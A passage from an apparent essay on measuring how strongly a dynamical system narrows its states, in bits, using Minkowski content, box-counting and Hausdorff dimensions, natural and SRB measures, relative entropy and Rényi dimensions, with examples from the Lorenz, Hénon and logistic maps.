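Suppose that the volume of the ε-neighbourhood divided by ε^(d − D0) tends to a definite, positive and finite limit as ε shrinks. This limit is the Minkowski content of the set, and it is the M in the formula. Falconer gives three examples in three dimensions:

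- The neighbourhood of a point is a ball of volume 4πε³/3, so M = 4π/3.
- The neighbourhood of a line segment of length l is sausage-shaped, with a volume of about πlε², so M = πl.
- The neighbourhood of a flat patch of area a is a slab with a volume of about 2aε, so M = 2a.

Minkowski content generalizes length and area to sets of any dimension. *p-adic fractal strings of arbitrary rational dimensions and Cantor strings* (2020) calls it a "fractal volume" and notes that Benoit Mandelbrot proposed using it to compare how gappy two fractals of the same dimension are.

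With a reference cube of volume 1, the constant lowers the fixed point's count from 30 bits to 27.9, because a ball of radius ε has about 4.2 times the volume of a cell of side ε. A limit cycle three times as long as the cube's side gets 16.8 bits instead of 20. A cycle a thousand times as long as the side, spread evenly through the cube, would get about 8.4 bits, fewer than the 9 for a flat square spanning the cube. The target with the lower dimension is therefore certain to get more bits only when ε is small enough.

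The Cantor set has no Minkowski content, because M never settles down. If 2ε is between 3^−(k+1) and 3^−k, its ε-neighbourhood consists of the 2^k intervals that remain after k rounds, each extended by ε at both ends. The total length is

2^k · (3^−k + 2ε)

Within this range, the length is linear in ε while ε^0.369 is curved, so their ratio first falls and then rises. When ε drops below the range, new gaps open in all 2^k intervals at once and the pattern repeats. *An Overview of Complex Fractal Dimensions* (2018) gives the ratio's recurring minimum and maximum as 2.4950 and 2.5830. The difference changes the Cantor set's count by only 0.05 bits. Averaging over many repetitions gives a single figure, which is about 2.52 by the formula in *The Geometry of p-Adic Fractal Strings* (2011).

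The oscillation can be larger for other sets. *Distance and tube zeta functions of fractals and arbitrary compact sets* (2015) considers Cantor sets made of two copies of themselves, each scaled by a factor a. As a approaches 1/2, the lowest and highest values both tend to 1 and the oscillation disappears. As a approaches 0, they tend to 2 and 4, so the count oscillates by a factor of 2, or one bit.

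The oscillation occurs because all the copies have the same scaling factor, so the gaps keep opening in step. It also occurs when the factors differ but are all whole-number powers of one number, such as 1/2 and 1/4. Both kinds of set are called lattice sets. The factors 1/2 and 1/3 are not whole-number powers of one number, so the gaps of different copies open at increasingly unrelated scales and the oscillation dies out. Freiberg and Lippold (2026), in *The regular n-flake dust in ℝ² is not Minkowski measurable*, cite a theorem by Gatzouras that every non-lattice set has a Minkowski content, in any number of dimensions, provided that the copies do not overlap.

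*Lattice self-similar sets on the real line are not Minkowski measurable* (Kombrink and Winter, 2018) completed the proof that lattice sets on a line never have a Minkowski content, provided, again, that the copies don't overlap and the set's dimension is below 1. Michel Lapidus conjectured in the 1990s that the same is true in more dimensions, except for sets of whole-number dimension such as a filled square. This is still unproved in general.

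Freiberg and Lippold proved that some sets in the plane have no Minkowski content. These sets consist of equally shrunken copies of themselves placed at the corners of a regular polygon. As ε grows, the holes in the ε-neighbourhood of such a set close one after another. If the set had a Minkowski content, the neighbourhood's area at small ε would be exactly a constant times a power of ε, and therefore smooth. But the area's second derivative is discontinuous at the scale where the last hole closes. Their proof requires a geometric condition on the scaling factor.

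These theorems do not apply directly to the Hénon or Lorenz attractors, which are not made up of exact scaled copies of themselves. Their bit counts may still include a small oscillation, but this would not affect the number of bits gained per digit in the long run.

### What survives a change of coordinates

The constant depends on the coordinates. Suppose we double the scale of the z-axis and leave x, y and ε unchanged. The reference region doubles in volume. A fixed point's neighbourhood is still a ball of radius ε, so its share of the region halves and the point gains one bit. A line segment along the z-axis doubles in length, so its neighbourhood also doubles in volume and its bit count stays the same. A segment along the x-axis has the same dimension but gains one bit, because its neighbourhood does not grow.

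The dimension itself does not change. Falconer's proof starts with a change of coordinates that multiplies distances by at most some factor K. If N sets of width ε cover the target, their images are N sets of width at most Kε that cover its image. The factor K shifts log(1/ε) by a fixed amount, which does not affect the limit, so the dimension cannot increase. If the reverse change multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor, the dimension cannot decrease either. On a closed and bounded region, every smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse meets both conditions.

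By a similar argument, if two people describe the same system in different smooth coordinates and each uses a uniform reference in their own coordinates, their bit counts differ by at most a fixed amount, however small ε is.

A change of coordinate that is continuous but not smooth can alter the dimension. The coordinate built from the Cantor function, which gave the Cantor set a length of 1/2, raises the set's dimension from 0.631 to 1, so the set no longer gains bits as the resolution improves.

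### Countable sets and Hausdorff dimension

The set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...} has a surprising box-counting dimension of 1/2, even though all of its points except 0 are isolated. The gap between 1/n and 1/(n + 1) is about 1/n², so the gaps exceed ε for roughly the first 1/√ε points, and each of those points needs its own interval. The other points all lie between 0 and about √ε, and another 1/√ε intervals of length ε cover them. The number of intervals N(ε) therefore grows like (1/ε)^(1/2). Falconer remarks that no one would regard this set as a fractal. It has a definite Minkowski content, as *Distance and tube zeta functions* notes, whereas the Cantor set has none.

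Hausdorff dimension, the main alternative to box-counting dimension, allows covering sets of different sizes. For a given exponent s, we cover the set with pieces no wider than δ, raise each piece's width to the power s, and add the results. We then find the smallest total any such cover can achieve and let δ shrink to zero. The Hausdorff dimension is the value of s below which this total tends to infinity and above which it tends to zero.

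We can cover the first point of {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...} with an interval of length δ/2, the next with one of length δ/4, and so on. For any positive s, the sum of the lengths, each raised to the power s, is a constant times δ^s, which tends to zero as δ does. The Hausdorff dimension is therefore 0, as it is for every countable set.

Hausdorff dimension is never larger than box-counting dimension, and for many regular sets, including the middle-thirds Cantor set, the two are equal. But the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have Hausdorff dimension 0 and box-counting dimension 1, because every box contains rational numbers.

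The box-counting dimension is the right one for the bit count because the enlarged target extends by the same ε around every point. At ε = 2^−10, the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, ...} gets about 3.5 bits when the reference is uniform on the unit interval, whereas the single point 0 gets 10. The lower figure is reasonable, since a randomly chosen number is much more likely to be within ε of some point of the set than within ε of 0. The rational numbers get 0 bits because every number is within ε of one of them.

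*Fractal Strings and Multifractal Zeta Functions* describes a set whose gaps have the same lengths as those of the Cantor set but are arranged differently. The length of an ε-neighbourhood on a line depends only on the lengths of the gaps, because the neighbourhood either fills a gap completely or extends ε into it from each end. Both sets therefore have the same box-counting dimension and get the same number of bits at every resolution, but the Hausdorff dimension is 0.631 for the Cantor set and 0 for the rearranged one.

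Hausdorff dimension is more useful for questions about a set itself, independent of any resolution. According to *Hausdorff measure and dimension*, it has the advantages of being defined for any set and being based on measures, which are mathematically convenient. Its main disadvantage is that it is often hard to compute. The Hausdorff dimension of a countable union is the supremum of the dimensions of its parts. Box-counting dimension lacks this property, because the rational numbers in [0, 1] together have dimension 1 even though each has dimension 0 on its own.

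### Dummy variables

All of these bit counts depend on the number of dimensions d. A commenter on Flint's essay objected that this makes his definition very sensitive to how we describe the system. If we add extra variables that the rule resets to zero at every step, the basin of attraction grows while the target stays the same size. By adding enough of them, we can make any system with an attractor look like as powerful an optimizer as we like. The commenter also gave a simpler example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0 and seems more powerful the larger we make the variable.

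The formula shows how large the effect is. With k extra variables, the state space has d + k dimensions. The attractor is the old attractor with k zeros appended to each state. It occupies as many boxes as before, so D0 does not change, and the codimension rises from d − D0 to d + k − D0. Leaving out the constant, the count rises by

k · log₂(1/ε)

At ε = 2^−10, each extra variable adds 10 bits. Adding three raises the Lorenz attractor's total from 9.4 bits to 39.4, which is more than a fixed point has in three dimensions, even though x, y and z move exactly as they did before.

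The commenter suggested using Occam's razor to choose the simplest adequate state space, but worried that the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. The commenter hoped that different observers would always agree to within a constant, as they do for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount. Bit counts also agree to within a constant under smooth changes of coordinates, but not when observers disagree about the number of variables, because k · log₂(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. Occam's razor would therefore have to fix the number of variables exactly.

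It can do this in the commenter's example because the extra variables do not help to predict x, y and z. This is harder in real systems. A full description of the fluid behind the Lorenz equations has many more variables, many of which die away quickly through friction. If we leave these out, we ignore some narrowing that happens, but if we include them, the number of bits depends mostly on how finely we describe the fluid.

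The commenter also suggested taking into account how many other optimizing systems have the same target. This might reduce the credit for the dummy variables, because very many rules send a variable to zero. But it requires a measure over possible rules, which is at least as hard to choose as a measure over states, and the commenter did not develop the idea.

We could also use the distribution of states after one step as the reference, instead of the distribution at the start. Every dummy variable would then already be zero in the reference and contribute no bits. This works only for variables that reset immediately. If a variable halves at each step, a reference taken after n steps removes only n of its log₂(1/ε) bits.

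The more reliable remedy is to compare only targets in the same state space. Dummy variables add the same number of bits to each target, so these bits cancel in the difference. At ε = 2^−10, the count for reaching the origin is 20.6 bits higher than the count for reaching the Lorenz attractor, with or without dummy variables. This difference is D0 · log₂(1/ε), the number of bits needed to specify which occupied cell the system is in, and at a given ε it depends only on the attractor. However, it measures how much freedom the attractor leaves, whereas the original count measured how much the system narrowed down its starting states.

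## The natural measure: where trajectories spend their time

Box-counting gives every occupied cell the same weight, however often the system visits it. For example, the attractor of the logistic map at r = 4, x → 4x(1 − x), fills the interval from 0 to 1, so box-counting assigns 0 bits to reaching it at every resolution. Yet a typical trajectory spends about 6.4% of its steps in the lowest hundredth of the interval and only about 0.6% in the hundredth around the middle. We can therefore also describe the target by a distribution over the attractor, which records how often the system is in each part of it.

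The share of time a trajectory spends in each region is easier to predict than the trajectory itself. We cannot predict the exact state of the Lorenz system for long, but almost every trajectory spends half its time on each side of the attractor in the long run. Dettmann observes that a small change in the starting state typically leaves the long-run averages of a chaotic system unchanged but alters those of a regular one.

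### Invariant measures

Suppose we draw a state at random from a distribution μ and apply the system's rule f once. If the new state again has the distribution μ, then μ is an invariant measure. In symbols, for every region A,

μ(f⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

where f⁻¹(A) is the set of states that the rule carries into A. If long-run shares of time settle down at all, they form an invariant measure, because moving a trajectory of n states on by one step exchanges only one state in n.

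Invariance alone does not determine a single distribution. The logistic map at r = 4 has a fixed point at 3/4, so the distribution with all its weight on 3/4 is invariant. The map also has a cycle that alternates between about 0.345 and 0.905, and the distribution with half its weight on each is invariant too. The n-step map stretches each of 2^n pieces of the interval over the whole interval, and each piece contains exactly one state that returns to itself after n steps. The map therefore has infinitely many cycles, all unstable, and each has its own invariant distribution. Any mixture of these distributions is also invariant.

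An invariant measure is ergodic if it is not a mixture of two different invariant measures. By George Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, if μ is ergodic, the share of time spent in each region equals the region's μ-weight for all starting states except a set of zero μ-weight. This is trivially true of the point mass at 3/4, because only the state 3/4 has any weight and it never moves. *SRB measures and Young towers for surface diffeomorphisms* (2019) notes that every ergodic measure describes almost all starting states if the measure itself defines "almost all". We need an outside standard to choose between ergodic measures, and the most natural one is volume.

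That standard excludes the unstable cycles of the logistic map. A trajectory settles on an unstable cycle only if it lands on it exactly, as the trajectory starting at 1/4 lands on 3/4. The starting states that lead to any of these cycles form a countable set, which has zero length.

### Physical and natural measures

An invariant measure μ is a physical measure if there is a set V of starting states with positive volume such that, for every x in V and every continuous function φ on the state space,

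[φ(x) + φ(f(x)) + ... + φ(fⁿ⁻¹(x))] / n → ∫ φ dμ as n → ∞

In continuous time, an integral over time replaces the sum. The set of all states with this property is the basin of μ.

The definition uses continuous functions instead of regions because a trajectory may approach its target without reaching it. A pendulum with friction never comes exactly to rest, so it spends zero share of its time at rest, although its physical measure is a point mass at the rest state. The average of any continuous function along the trajectory still tends to the function's value at rest. The share of time a trajectory spends in a region converges to the region's μ-weight as long as μ puts no weight on the region's boundary.

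The natural measure of an attractor is a physical measure whose basin contains almost all the volume of the attractor's basin. An attractor can have several physical measures, but at most one natural measure.

Both definitions use volume only to decide which sets of starting states are negligible. The same sets are negligible under any reference measure with a positive density, so the natural measure, unlike the bit counts, does not depend on which such measure we choose.

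### The logistic map at r = 4

For the logistic map we can calculate the natural measure exactly. Write x = sin²(πθ/2), with θ between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(u) cos²(u) = sin²(2u), a step of the logistic map becomes

θ → 2θ if θ ≤ 1/2, and θ → 2 − 2θ if θ > 1/2

This is the tent map. Each short interval of length l has two preimages of length l/2, so the uniform distribution of θ is invariant. In binary, each step deletes the first digit of θ and, if that digit was 1, switches every remaining digit between 0 and 1. The digits of a randomly drawn θ are independent fair coin tosses, so by the law of large numbers the share of steps that θ spends in any interval tends to the interval's length. The exceptions have zero length in total. (They include every number a computer can store. A program that iterates the tent map from a stored number with some fifty binary digits reaches exactly 0 after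 about fifty steps.)

Translating back to x, the share of time spent below x is (2/π) arcsin √x, and its derivative is the natural density:

p(x) = 1 / (π √(x(1 − x)))

The density is 2/π ≈ 0.64 at the midpoint and grows without limit towards both ends. A typical trajectory spends one third of its time in the middle half of the interval, from 1/4 to 3/4.

### Relative entropy

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from a reference distribution. If μ has density p and the reference has density q, then

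D(μ‖reference) = ∫ p log₂(p/q) dx

and for a finite list of outcomes a sum replaces the integral. It is the average number of bits by which an observation drawn from μ favours μ over the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Yudkowsky's count for a target whose states all rank equally is a special case of relative entropy. If the reference is uniform and μ is uniform on a target that occupies a share w of the state space, then p/q is 1/w everywhere on the target, and the relative entropy is −log₂ w.

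For the logistic map, the uniform reference has q = 1. The average of ln(sin u) over a quarter turn is −ln 2, so the average of log₂ x under the natural measure is −2, and by symmetry so is the average of log₂(1 − x). Therefore

D = ∫ p log₂ p dx = −log₂ π + 2 = log₂(4/π) ≈ 0.35 bits

A system that spent its time evenly over π/4 of the interval, or about 79%, would have the same value. The value for the set alone is 0 bits, because the set is the whole interval. Whether uneven visiting should count toward the number of bits is a separate question.

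This result does not depend on the resolution ε. If we divide the interval into cells and compare the share of time spent in each cell with its share of the length, the relative entropy is 0.08 bits with four cells, 0.33 with 1,024 and 0.348 with about a million, and it approaches 0.3485. For the Lorenz attractor, the count doubled from 9.4 to 18.8 bits between the last two of these resolutions, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks.

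A distribution can never get fewer bits than the set that contains it. If μ lies within a target with share w of a uniform reference, then

D(μ‖reference) = −log₂ w + D(μ‖uniform on the target)

and the last term is never negative. At r = 3.9, where the logistic map's attractor has a share of about 0.88, the first term is the earlier 0.18 bits, and any unevenness adds to it.

The 0.35 bits still depend on the choice of reference. Relabelling the states doesn't change the relative entropy if the reference changes with them. But if we instead choose a reference that is uniform in θ, it equals the natural measure, and the relative entropy is 0 bits. The order of the two distributions also matters, since the relative entropy of the original uniform distribution against the natural measure is about 0.21 bits. A natural measure that puts all its weight on a set of zero volume has no density, and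 its relative entropy against volume is infinite. To get a finite number of bits for such a measure, we again have to choose a resolution.

### SRB measures

SRB measures, named after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen, are defined by their internal structure, whereas physical measures are defined by their basins. The unstable manifold of a state is the set of states whose distance from it shrinks exponentially when time runs backwards. On the Hénon attractor, these manifolds are the long curves that make up the layers of the band. An invariant measure is an SRB measure if it has a positive Lyapunov exponent almost everywhere and if, when we split it among the unstable manifolds, its distribution on almost every one has a density with respect to length (or area, if there are several stretching directions). The measure usually has no density across the layers.

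Young's 2002 survey, *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?*, describes a construction that explains the smoothness. The construction spreads weight evenly along a short piece of an unstable curve, lets the system carry it forward, and averages the resulting distributions over the first n steps. When the stretching is uniform, any limit of these averages as n grows is an SRB measure. Each step spreads the weight along a longer curve, and because neighbouring pieces stretch by nearly the same factor, the density never becomes very uneven.

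An ergodic SRB measure with no zero exponents is always a physical measure, as Young explains. Almost every point of some unstable curve, measured by length, has the long-run averages given by the SRB measure. A stable manifold passes through each such point, and all the states on it approach one another and so have the same long-run averages. Stable manifolds that cross one short curve in a set of positive length also cross neighbouring curves in sets of positive length, so together they occupy a positive volume of starting states.

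A physical measure need not be SRB. A point mass on a stable fixed point is physical but not SRB, because no direction stretches there. A physical measure with a positive Lyapunov exponent can also fail to be SRB, as in the figure-eight attractor. This attractor contains a saddle point, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. Trajectories that leave the saddle on either side loop back to it. Nearby trajectories follow the two loops ever more closely and spend ever longer near the saddle, so the physical measure is a point mass there. This measure has a positive Lyapunov exponent but no density along the unstable curve, because it is concentrated at a single point.

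Some authors use "SRB measure" for any physical measure. Young advises against this, because physical measures do not distinguish chaotic attractors from simple equilibria.

### Where existence is proved

Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen settled the hyperbolic case in the 1970s. In Young's statement of the result, for maps with continuous second derivatives, each hyperbolic attractor that does not split into smaller ones has exactly one SRB measure, and almost every starting state in the basin, by volume, has long-run averages equal to the averages under that measure. Birkhoff's theorem does not imply this, because it covers only almost every state with respect to the measure, and those states lie on an attractor that usually has zero volume. The system's long-run distributions under small random disturbances also converge to the SRB measure as the disturbances shrink to zero. Real systems are always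 slightly noisy, so this is a good reason to prefer it to the other invariant measures.

Tucker's computer-assisted proof that the Lorenz attractor is chaotic, announced in 1999 and published in full in 2002, also implies that the attractor has an SRB measure. As Caby (2026) explains in *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems*, Tucker showed that the attractor is singular-hyperbolic, a version of hyperbolicity that allows for the fixed point at the origin, and every such attractor has an SRB measure. A computer could verify singular hyperbolicity because the property persists under small changes to the equations, so a finite calculation with bounded errors is enough.

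The Hénon map folds its attractor, and near the folds the stretching and squeezing directions become hard to tell apart. Michael Benedicks and Young proved in 1993 that for every sufficiently small b > 0, the map has a unique SRB measure for a set of values of a just below 2 that has positive length. Benedicks and Marcelo Viana later showed that for such maps, trajectories from almost every state in the attractor's basin are distributed according to this measure. Caby notes that it is still an open problem whether an SRB measure exists at the classical values of a and b.

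According to *Strong regularity* (2019), every proven parameter has intervals arbitrarily close to it in which, for typical values, the map has infinitely many stable cycles. The paper also reports that the attractors at the proven parameters have a dimension close to 1, so they are nearly curves. Whether an SRB measure is typical depends on what "typical" means. *Coexistence of invariant sets with and without SRB measures in Hénon family* (2010) reports that for each b the map has no SRB measure at a topologically generic set of values of a, and that for almost every small positive b it has one at a set of positive length. Young's survey describes the same split for the logistic family, where Jakobson's chaotic parameters occupy a positive length although a dense open set of parameters has a stable cycle. Mikhail Lyubich proved that these two sets together contain almost every parameter,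 so the logistic map has a natural measure for almost every r. If that measure lies on a cycle, its relative entropy against uniform length is infinite.

Caby proved that the Rössler equations, another standard chaotic system with three variables, have an attractor with an SRB measure for a set of values of the parameter c that has positive length and lies within 0.00006 of the classical 5.7. The proof does not cover 5.7 itself, and it produces small attractors near one particular trajectory, not necessarily the large one that appears in simulations. Caby also cites Galias, who varied the other two parameters instead and found a stable cycle at values less than 2 × 10⁻²² from the classical ones.

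Viana conjectured that a smooth system has a physical measure if its Lyapunov exponents are non-zero at almost every state. Burguet (2021), in *SRB measures for C^∞ surface diffeomorphisms*, proved a stronger statement for infinitely differentiable invertible maps of closed surfaces. Such a map has an SRB measure if and only if trajectories from a set of positive area have a positive exponent, and the basins of its SRB measures contain almost all of that set. Buzzi, Crovisier and Sarig (2022), in *Another proof of Burguet's existence theorem for SRB measures*, proved the existence part by a different method, which was useful because Burguet's first version contained a false geometric claim that he later corrected. Buzzi (2026), in *Discontinuity of Lyapunov exponents vs Entropy for smooth surface diffeomorphisms*, treats the conjecture as established in this case.

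By Burguet's theorem, the Hénon map has an SRB measure at the classical parameters if the computed exponent of 0.419 is the true long-run rate for a positive area of starting states. The theorem is for closed surfaces, but we can extend the Hénon map from a disc that it carries into itself to a smooth map of a sphere. Computed trajectories cannot settle whether the exponent is the true rate for such a set, just as they cannot settle whether the map is chaotic.

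The theorem needs a larger exponent when the map has fewer derivatives. For a map with r derivatives, Burguet requires the exponent to exceed 1/r times the fastest exponential growth rate of the derivative anywhere on the surface. He announced examples that meet this threshold exactly, in which trajectories from a positive area of starting states have a positive exponent but spend almost all their time near a saddle. In more dimensions, smoothness alone is not enough. *Generalized u-Gibbs measures for C^∞ diffeomorphisms* (2025) combines a version of the figure-eight attractor with a separate chaotic system. The combined system has a positive exponent at every state but no SRB measure.

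Even where a natural measure exists, it may be impossible to compute. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs logistic maps with computable parameters and a unique physical measure, for which computing the measure is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem). No algorithm can do that, so no general method can produce the bit count for every such map.

### Averages that never settle

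Bowen's eye is the standard example of a system without a natural measure. Trajectories joining its two saddle points in both directions form the outline of an eye. Trajectories inside spiral outwards towards this outline and pause near each saddle in turn, for longer the closer they are to the outline. Suppose that near both saddles, states approach twice as fast as they leave. Each pause then lasts about twice as long as the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and by the end of each one the trajectory has spent about two thirds of its time so far near the current saddle. The share of time spent near each saddle therefore keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

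Almost every starting state inside the eye behaves in this way, so the system has no natural measure and a count based on one is undefined. The outline itself is a perfectly good target, and box-counting treats it like a limit cycle. (Some authors, including those of *Generalized u-Gibbs measures*, use the name Bowen's eye for the figure-eight attractor, whose averages do settle.)

Averages can also fail to converge in chaotic families. *Hénon maps*, a list of open problems by Xénelkis de Hénon (2023), cites a theorem by Franz Hofbauer and Gerhard Keller that for uncountably many quadratic maps of the line, almost every bounded trajectory has averages that never converge. By Lyubich's theorem, the parameters of these maps form a set of zero length. For surface maps with derivatives of every order, Burguet's theorem implies that states with both exponential separation (a positive exponent)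 and averages that never converge form a set of zero area.

Averages can also settle on something unexpected. Huyi Hu and Young studied maps that stretch and squeeze like the torus map everywhere except at one fixed point, where the stretching factor is exactly 1. Trajectories leave the neighbourhood of this point so slowly that the share of time they spend near it tends to one. They continue to return to the rest of the torus, but the natural measure is a point mass. The set and the measure then give opposite answers:

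| System | Natural measure | Bits for the set | Relative entropy of the natural measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus map | uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic map at r = 4 | has a density | 0 | 0.35 |
| Hu and Young's maps | point mass | 0 | infinite |
| Lorenz | SRB measure | infinite | infinite |
| Bowen's eye | none | infinite | undefined |

The reference here is uniform volume, without any limit on resolution.

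### Several natural measures

A system can have more than one attractor, each with its own natural measure. *Coexistence phenomena in the Hénon family* (2018) proves that the Hénon map has two chaotic attractors at once for a set of parameters (a, b) with positive area. If their basins are separate regions, we can still treat each attractor as a target in its own basin.

Ittai Kan found a harder case in 1994. His example is a map of a cylinder, with an angle θ measured in turns and a height t between 0 and 1:

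(θ, t) → (3θ, t + t(1 − t) cos(2πθ)/32), keeping only the fractional part of 3θ

The bottom circle, t = 0, and the top circle, t = 1, each map onto themselves. The angle spends equal time in equal arcs, so both circles have a uniform natural measure. Near the bottom circle, each step multiplies the height by about 1 + cos(2πθ)/32. The average logarithm of this factor is about −0.00024, so the bottom circle attracts on average, and by symmetry so does the top one. But any patch, however small, contains states whose angles stay near 1/2 for a long time, which moves them down, and others whose angles stay near 0, which moves them up. Every patch therefore contains a positive area of states that go to each circle.

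The two basins have equal area and are intermingled everywhere. If we know the starting state only to finite precision, we cannot tell which circle the system will approach, and an arbitrarily small push can change the outcome. Neither circle satisfies Flint's definition on its own, because no region around it belongs entirely to its basin.

### Milnor's definition of an attractor

For the same reason, Kan's circles are not attractors in the sense used so far. John Milnor proposed a definition in 1985 that includes them. A closed set A is an attractor in Milnor's sense if

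1. the set of starting states whose trajectories approach A has positive volume, and
2. no smaller closed set inside A attracts all of the same starting states, apart from a set of zero volume.

The first condition requires only a positive chance that a trajectory approaches the set, not that the set attract a whole surrounding region. The second excludes any part of the set that could be removed while the rest still attracted almost all the same trajectories. Each of Kan's circles satisfies both conditions.

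Milnor's definition can also give a smaller target than the one based on nested images. Xénelkis de Hénon describes a polynomial map of an interval, found by Henk Bruin, Keller, Tomasz Nowicki and Sebastian van Strien. Some of its trajectories come close to every point of an interval, but almost every trajectory approaches a Cantor set inside it. The nested images shrink only to the interval, whereas Milnor's attractor is the Cantor set. No one knows whether any Hénon map has an attractor of this kind.

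Milnor's definition of an attractor does not depend on how much time trajectories spend in each part of it. In Bowen's eye, the attractor is the whole outline because trajectories keep passing close to every point of it. This holds even though the share of time they spend away from the two saddles tends to zero. In Hu and Young's maps, the attractor is the whole torus, even though the natural measure is concentrated at a single point.

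## Information and correlation dimensions: bits for a distribution

A singular measure puts all its weight on a set of zero volume, as the natural measure of the Lorenz system does. To get a finite relative entropy for it, we divide the state space into boxes of side ε, record the share of time a typical trajectory spends in each box, and compare these shares with the reference.

### The information dimension

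Let the reference be uniform on a unit cube with d dimensions, and let 1/ε be a whole number. The cube then contains (1/ε)^d boxes, and each has a reference weight of ε^d. If p_i is the natural measure of box i, the relative entropy is

bits(ε) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / ε^d) = d · log₂(1/ε) − H(ε)

where H(ε) = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i), and both sums run over the boxes with positive weight. H(ε) is the Shannon entropy of the boxed distribution. Farmer (1982), in *Information Dimension and the Probabilistic Structure of Chaos*, interprets it as the information that an observer gains from one isolated measurement of precision ε, if the observer already knows the natural measure but has not looked at the system recently. An observer who thought all boxes equally likely would gain d · log₂(1/ε) bits from the same measurement. The count is the difference, so it is the number of bits about the system's position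 that we already have once we know its natural measure.

The information dimension is the rate at which H(ε) grows as the resolution improves:

D1 = limit of H(ε) / log₂(1/ε) as ε → 0

According to Farmer, Balatoni and Rényi defined this quantity in 1956 as the dimension of a probability distribution. Substituting it into the count gives

bits(ε) ≈ (d − D1) · log₂(1/ε)

This is the formula for a set, with D1 replacing D0. If every occupied box had the same weight, H(ε) would be the logarithm of the number of occupied boxes, and D1 would equal D0. Unequal weights make the entropy smaller, so D1 is never larger than D0.

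A distribution with a continuous density has D1 = d. At small scales the density is nearly flat within each box, so halving ε splits the box into 2^d parts of nearly equal weight and adds d bits to the entropy. The growing terms then cancel, and the count converges to the ordinary relative entropy, which is 0.35 bits for the logistic map at r = 4. Farmer checked the harder case of r = 3.7, where the density has infinitely many spikes. The entropy still grew by one bit per halving, because the spikes shrink quickly and do not become more numerous at finer scales.

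The result is different when the spikes do multiply. Farmer starts with a uniform distribution on the unit interval and moves weight inward until the middle third has about 77.3% and each outer third about 11.4%. He then redistributes the weight within each third in the same proportions, and repeats this indefinitely. Every interval keeps some weight, so the count for the set is 0 bits at every resolution. But D1 is ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.631, the same as for a distribution spread evenly over the middle-thirds Cantor set. The count for the distribution therefore grows by 0.37 bits per halving of ε.

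This can happen in a smooth chaotic system. Farmer, Ott and Yorke (1982), in *The Dimension of Chaotic Attractors*, discuss a map that Sinai studied:

(x, y) → (x + y + δ cos(2πy), x + 2y), keeping only the fractional parts

When δ is small, the attractor is the whole square, but trajectories concentrate in diagonal bands, and magnifying a band shows further bands within it. The paper puts the dimension of the natural measure between one and two. It also points out that a trajectory may eventually come close to every point but take an enormous time to do so.

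### A family of counts

The information dimension averages log₂(1/p_i) over visits. Other averages give more or less influence to the boxes that the system visits most. The Rényi entropy of order q is

H_q(ε) = log₂(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q)

for any q ≥ 0 except 1, and its limit as q approaches 1 is the Shannon entropy. Hentschel and Procaccia introduced the corresponding dimensions in *The infinite number of generalized dimensions of fractals and strange attractors* (1983):

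D_q = limit of H_q(ε) / log₂(1/ε) as ε → 0

There is a matching family of divergences, of which relative entropy is the member of order 1. The Rényi divergence of order q between weights p_i and reference weights r_i is

log₂(Σ p_i^q r_i^(1−q)) / (q − 1)

With a uniform reference, every r_i is ε^d. The factor r_i^(1−q) then comes out of the sum as ε^(d(1−q)), whose logarithm is d(q − 1) · log₂(1/ε). Dividing by q − 1 gives

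bits_q(ε) = d · log₂(1/ε) − H_q(ε) ≈ (d − D_q) · log₂(1/ε)

The equality is a known theorem. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) states it for every order from 0 to infinity. The approximation follows from the definition of D_q and ignores any part of the count that grows more slowly than log₂(1/ε).

Each order answers a different question about the target:

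- At order 0, every occupied box contributes 1 to the sum, so the count is the logarithm of the share of boxes that are occupied, with a minus sign. This is the box-counting result for the set.
- At order 1, the count is the relative entropy.
- At order 2, the sum of p_i² is the chance that two independent visits fall in the same box. The count is the logarithm of how many times more likely this coincidence is than under the uniform reference.
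- At infinite order, only the most visited box matters. The count is the logarithm of how many times more often the system visits it than the reference would.

The order-2 dimension, D2, is the correlation dimension that Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced in 1983. For small r, the share of pairs of visits less than a distance r apart grows like r^D2, which makes D2 convenient to estimate from recorded data. The article *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* shows that D_q for other orders can be computed by averaging the same neighbour counts differently.

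*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* notes that as q increases, the entropy never increases and the divergence never decreases. The number of bits therefore rises or stays the same as we move from the set to the relative entropy and then to the coincidence count.

A machine is meant to place a part at a marked point on a track one metre long. Half the time it places the part exactly on the mark, and the other half the part lands at a uniformly random point on the track. We divide the track into 1,024 boxes. The box with the mark has a weight of about 1/2 and the others have 1/2,048 each, so the entropy is about ½ · 1 + ½ · 11 = 6 bits and the relative entropy is about 10 − 6 = 4 bits. The order-2 count is about 8 bits, because two parts share a box about a quarter of the time. The order-0 count is 0 bits, because the part can land anywhere. At infinite order, the count is about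 9 bits.

Rényi proved that for a mixture of exact points and a smooth density, D1 equals the weight of the smooth part, as *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) and *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) report. For the machine, D1 is therefore 1/2, and the relative entropy grows by half a bit each time ε halves. D0 is 1 and D2 is 0, so a higher order gives more weight to the hits and less to the misses.

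### The generalized baker's map

For the Lorenz and Hénon attractors we can only estimate these dimensions numerically. Farmer and colleagues use a simpler chaotic system, the generalized baker's map, for which we can calculate all of them by hand. In the form that Weisstein (1999), in *Baker's Map*, gives, and with the parameter values chosen here, it acts on the unit square as follows:

- If y < 0.1, then (x, y) → (x/4, y/0.1).
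- If y ≥ 0.1, then (x, y) → (3/4 + x/4, (y − 0.1)/0.9).

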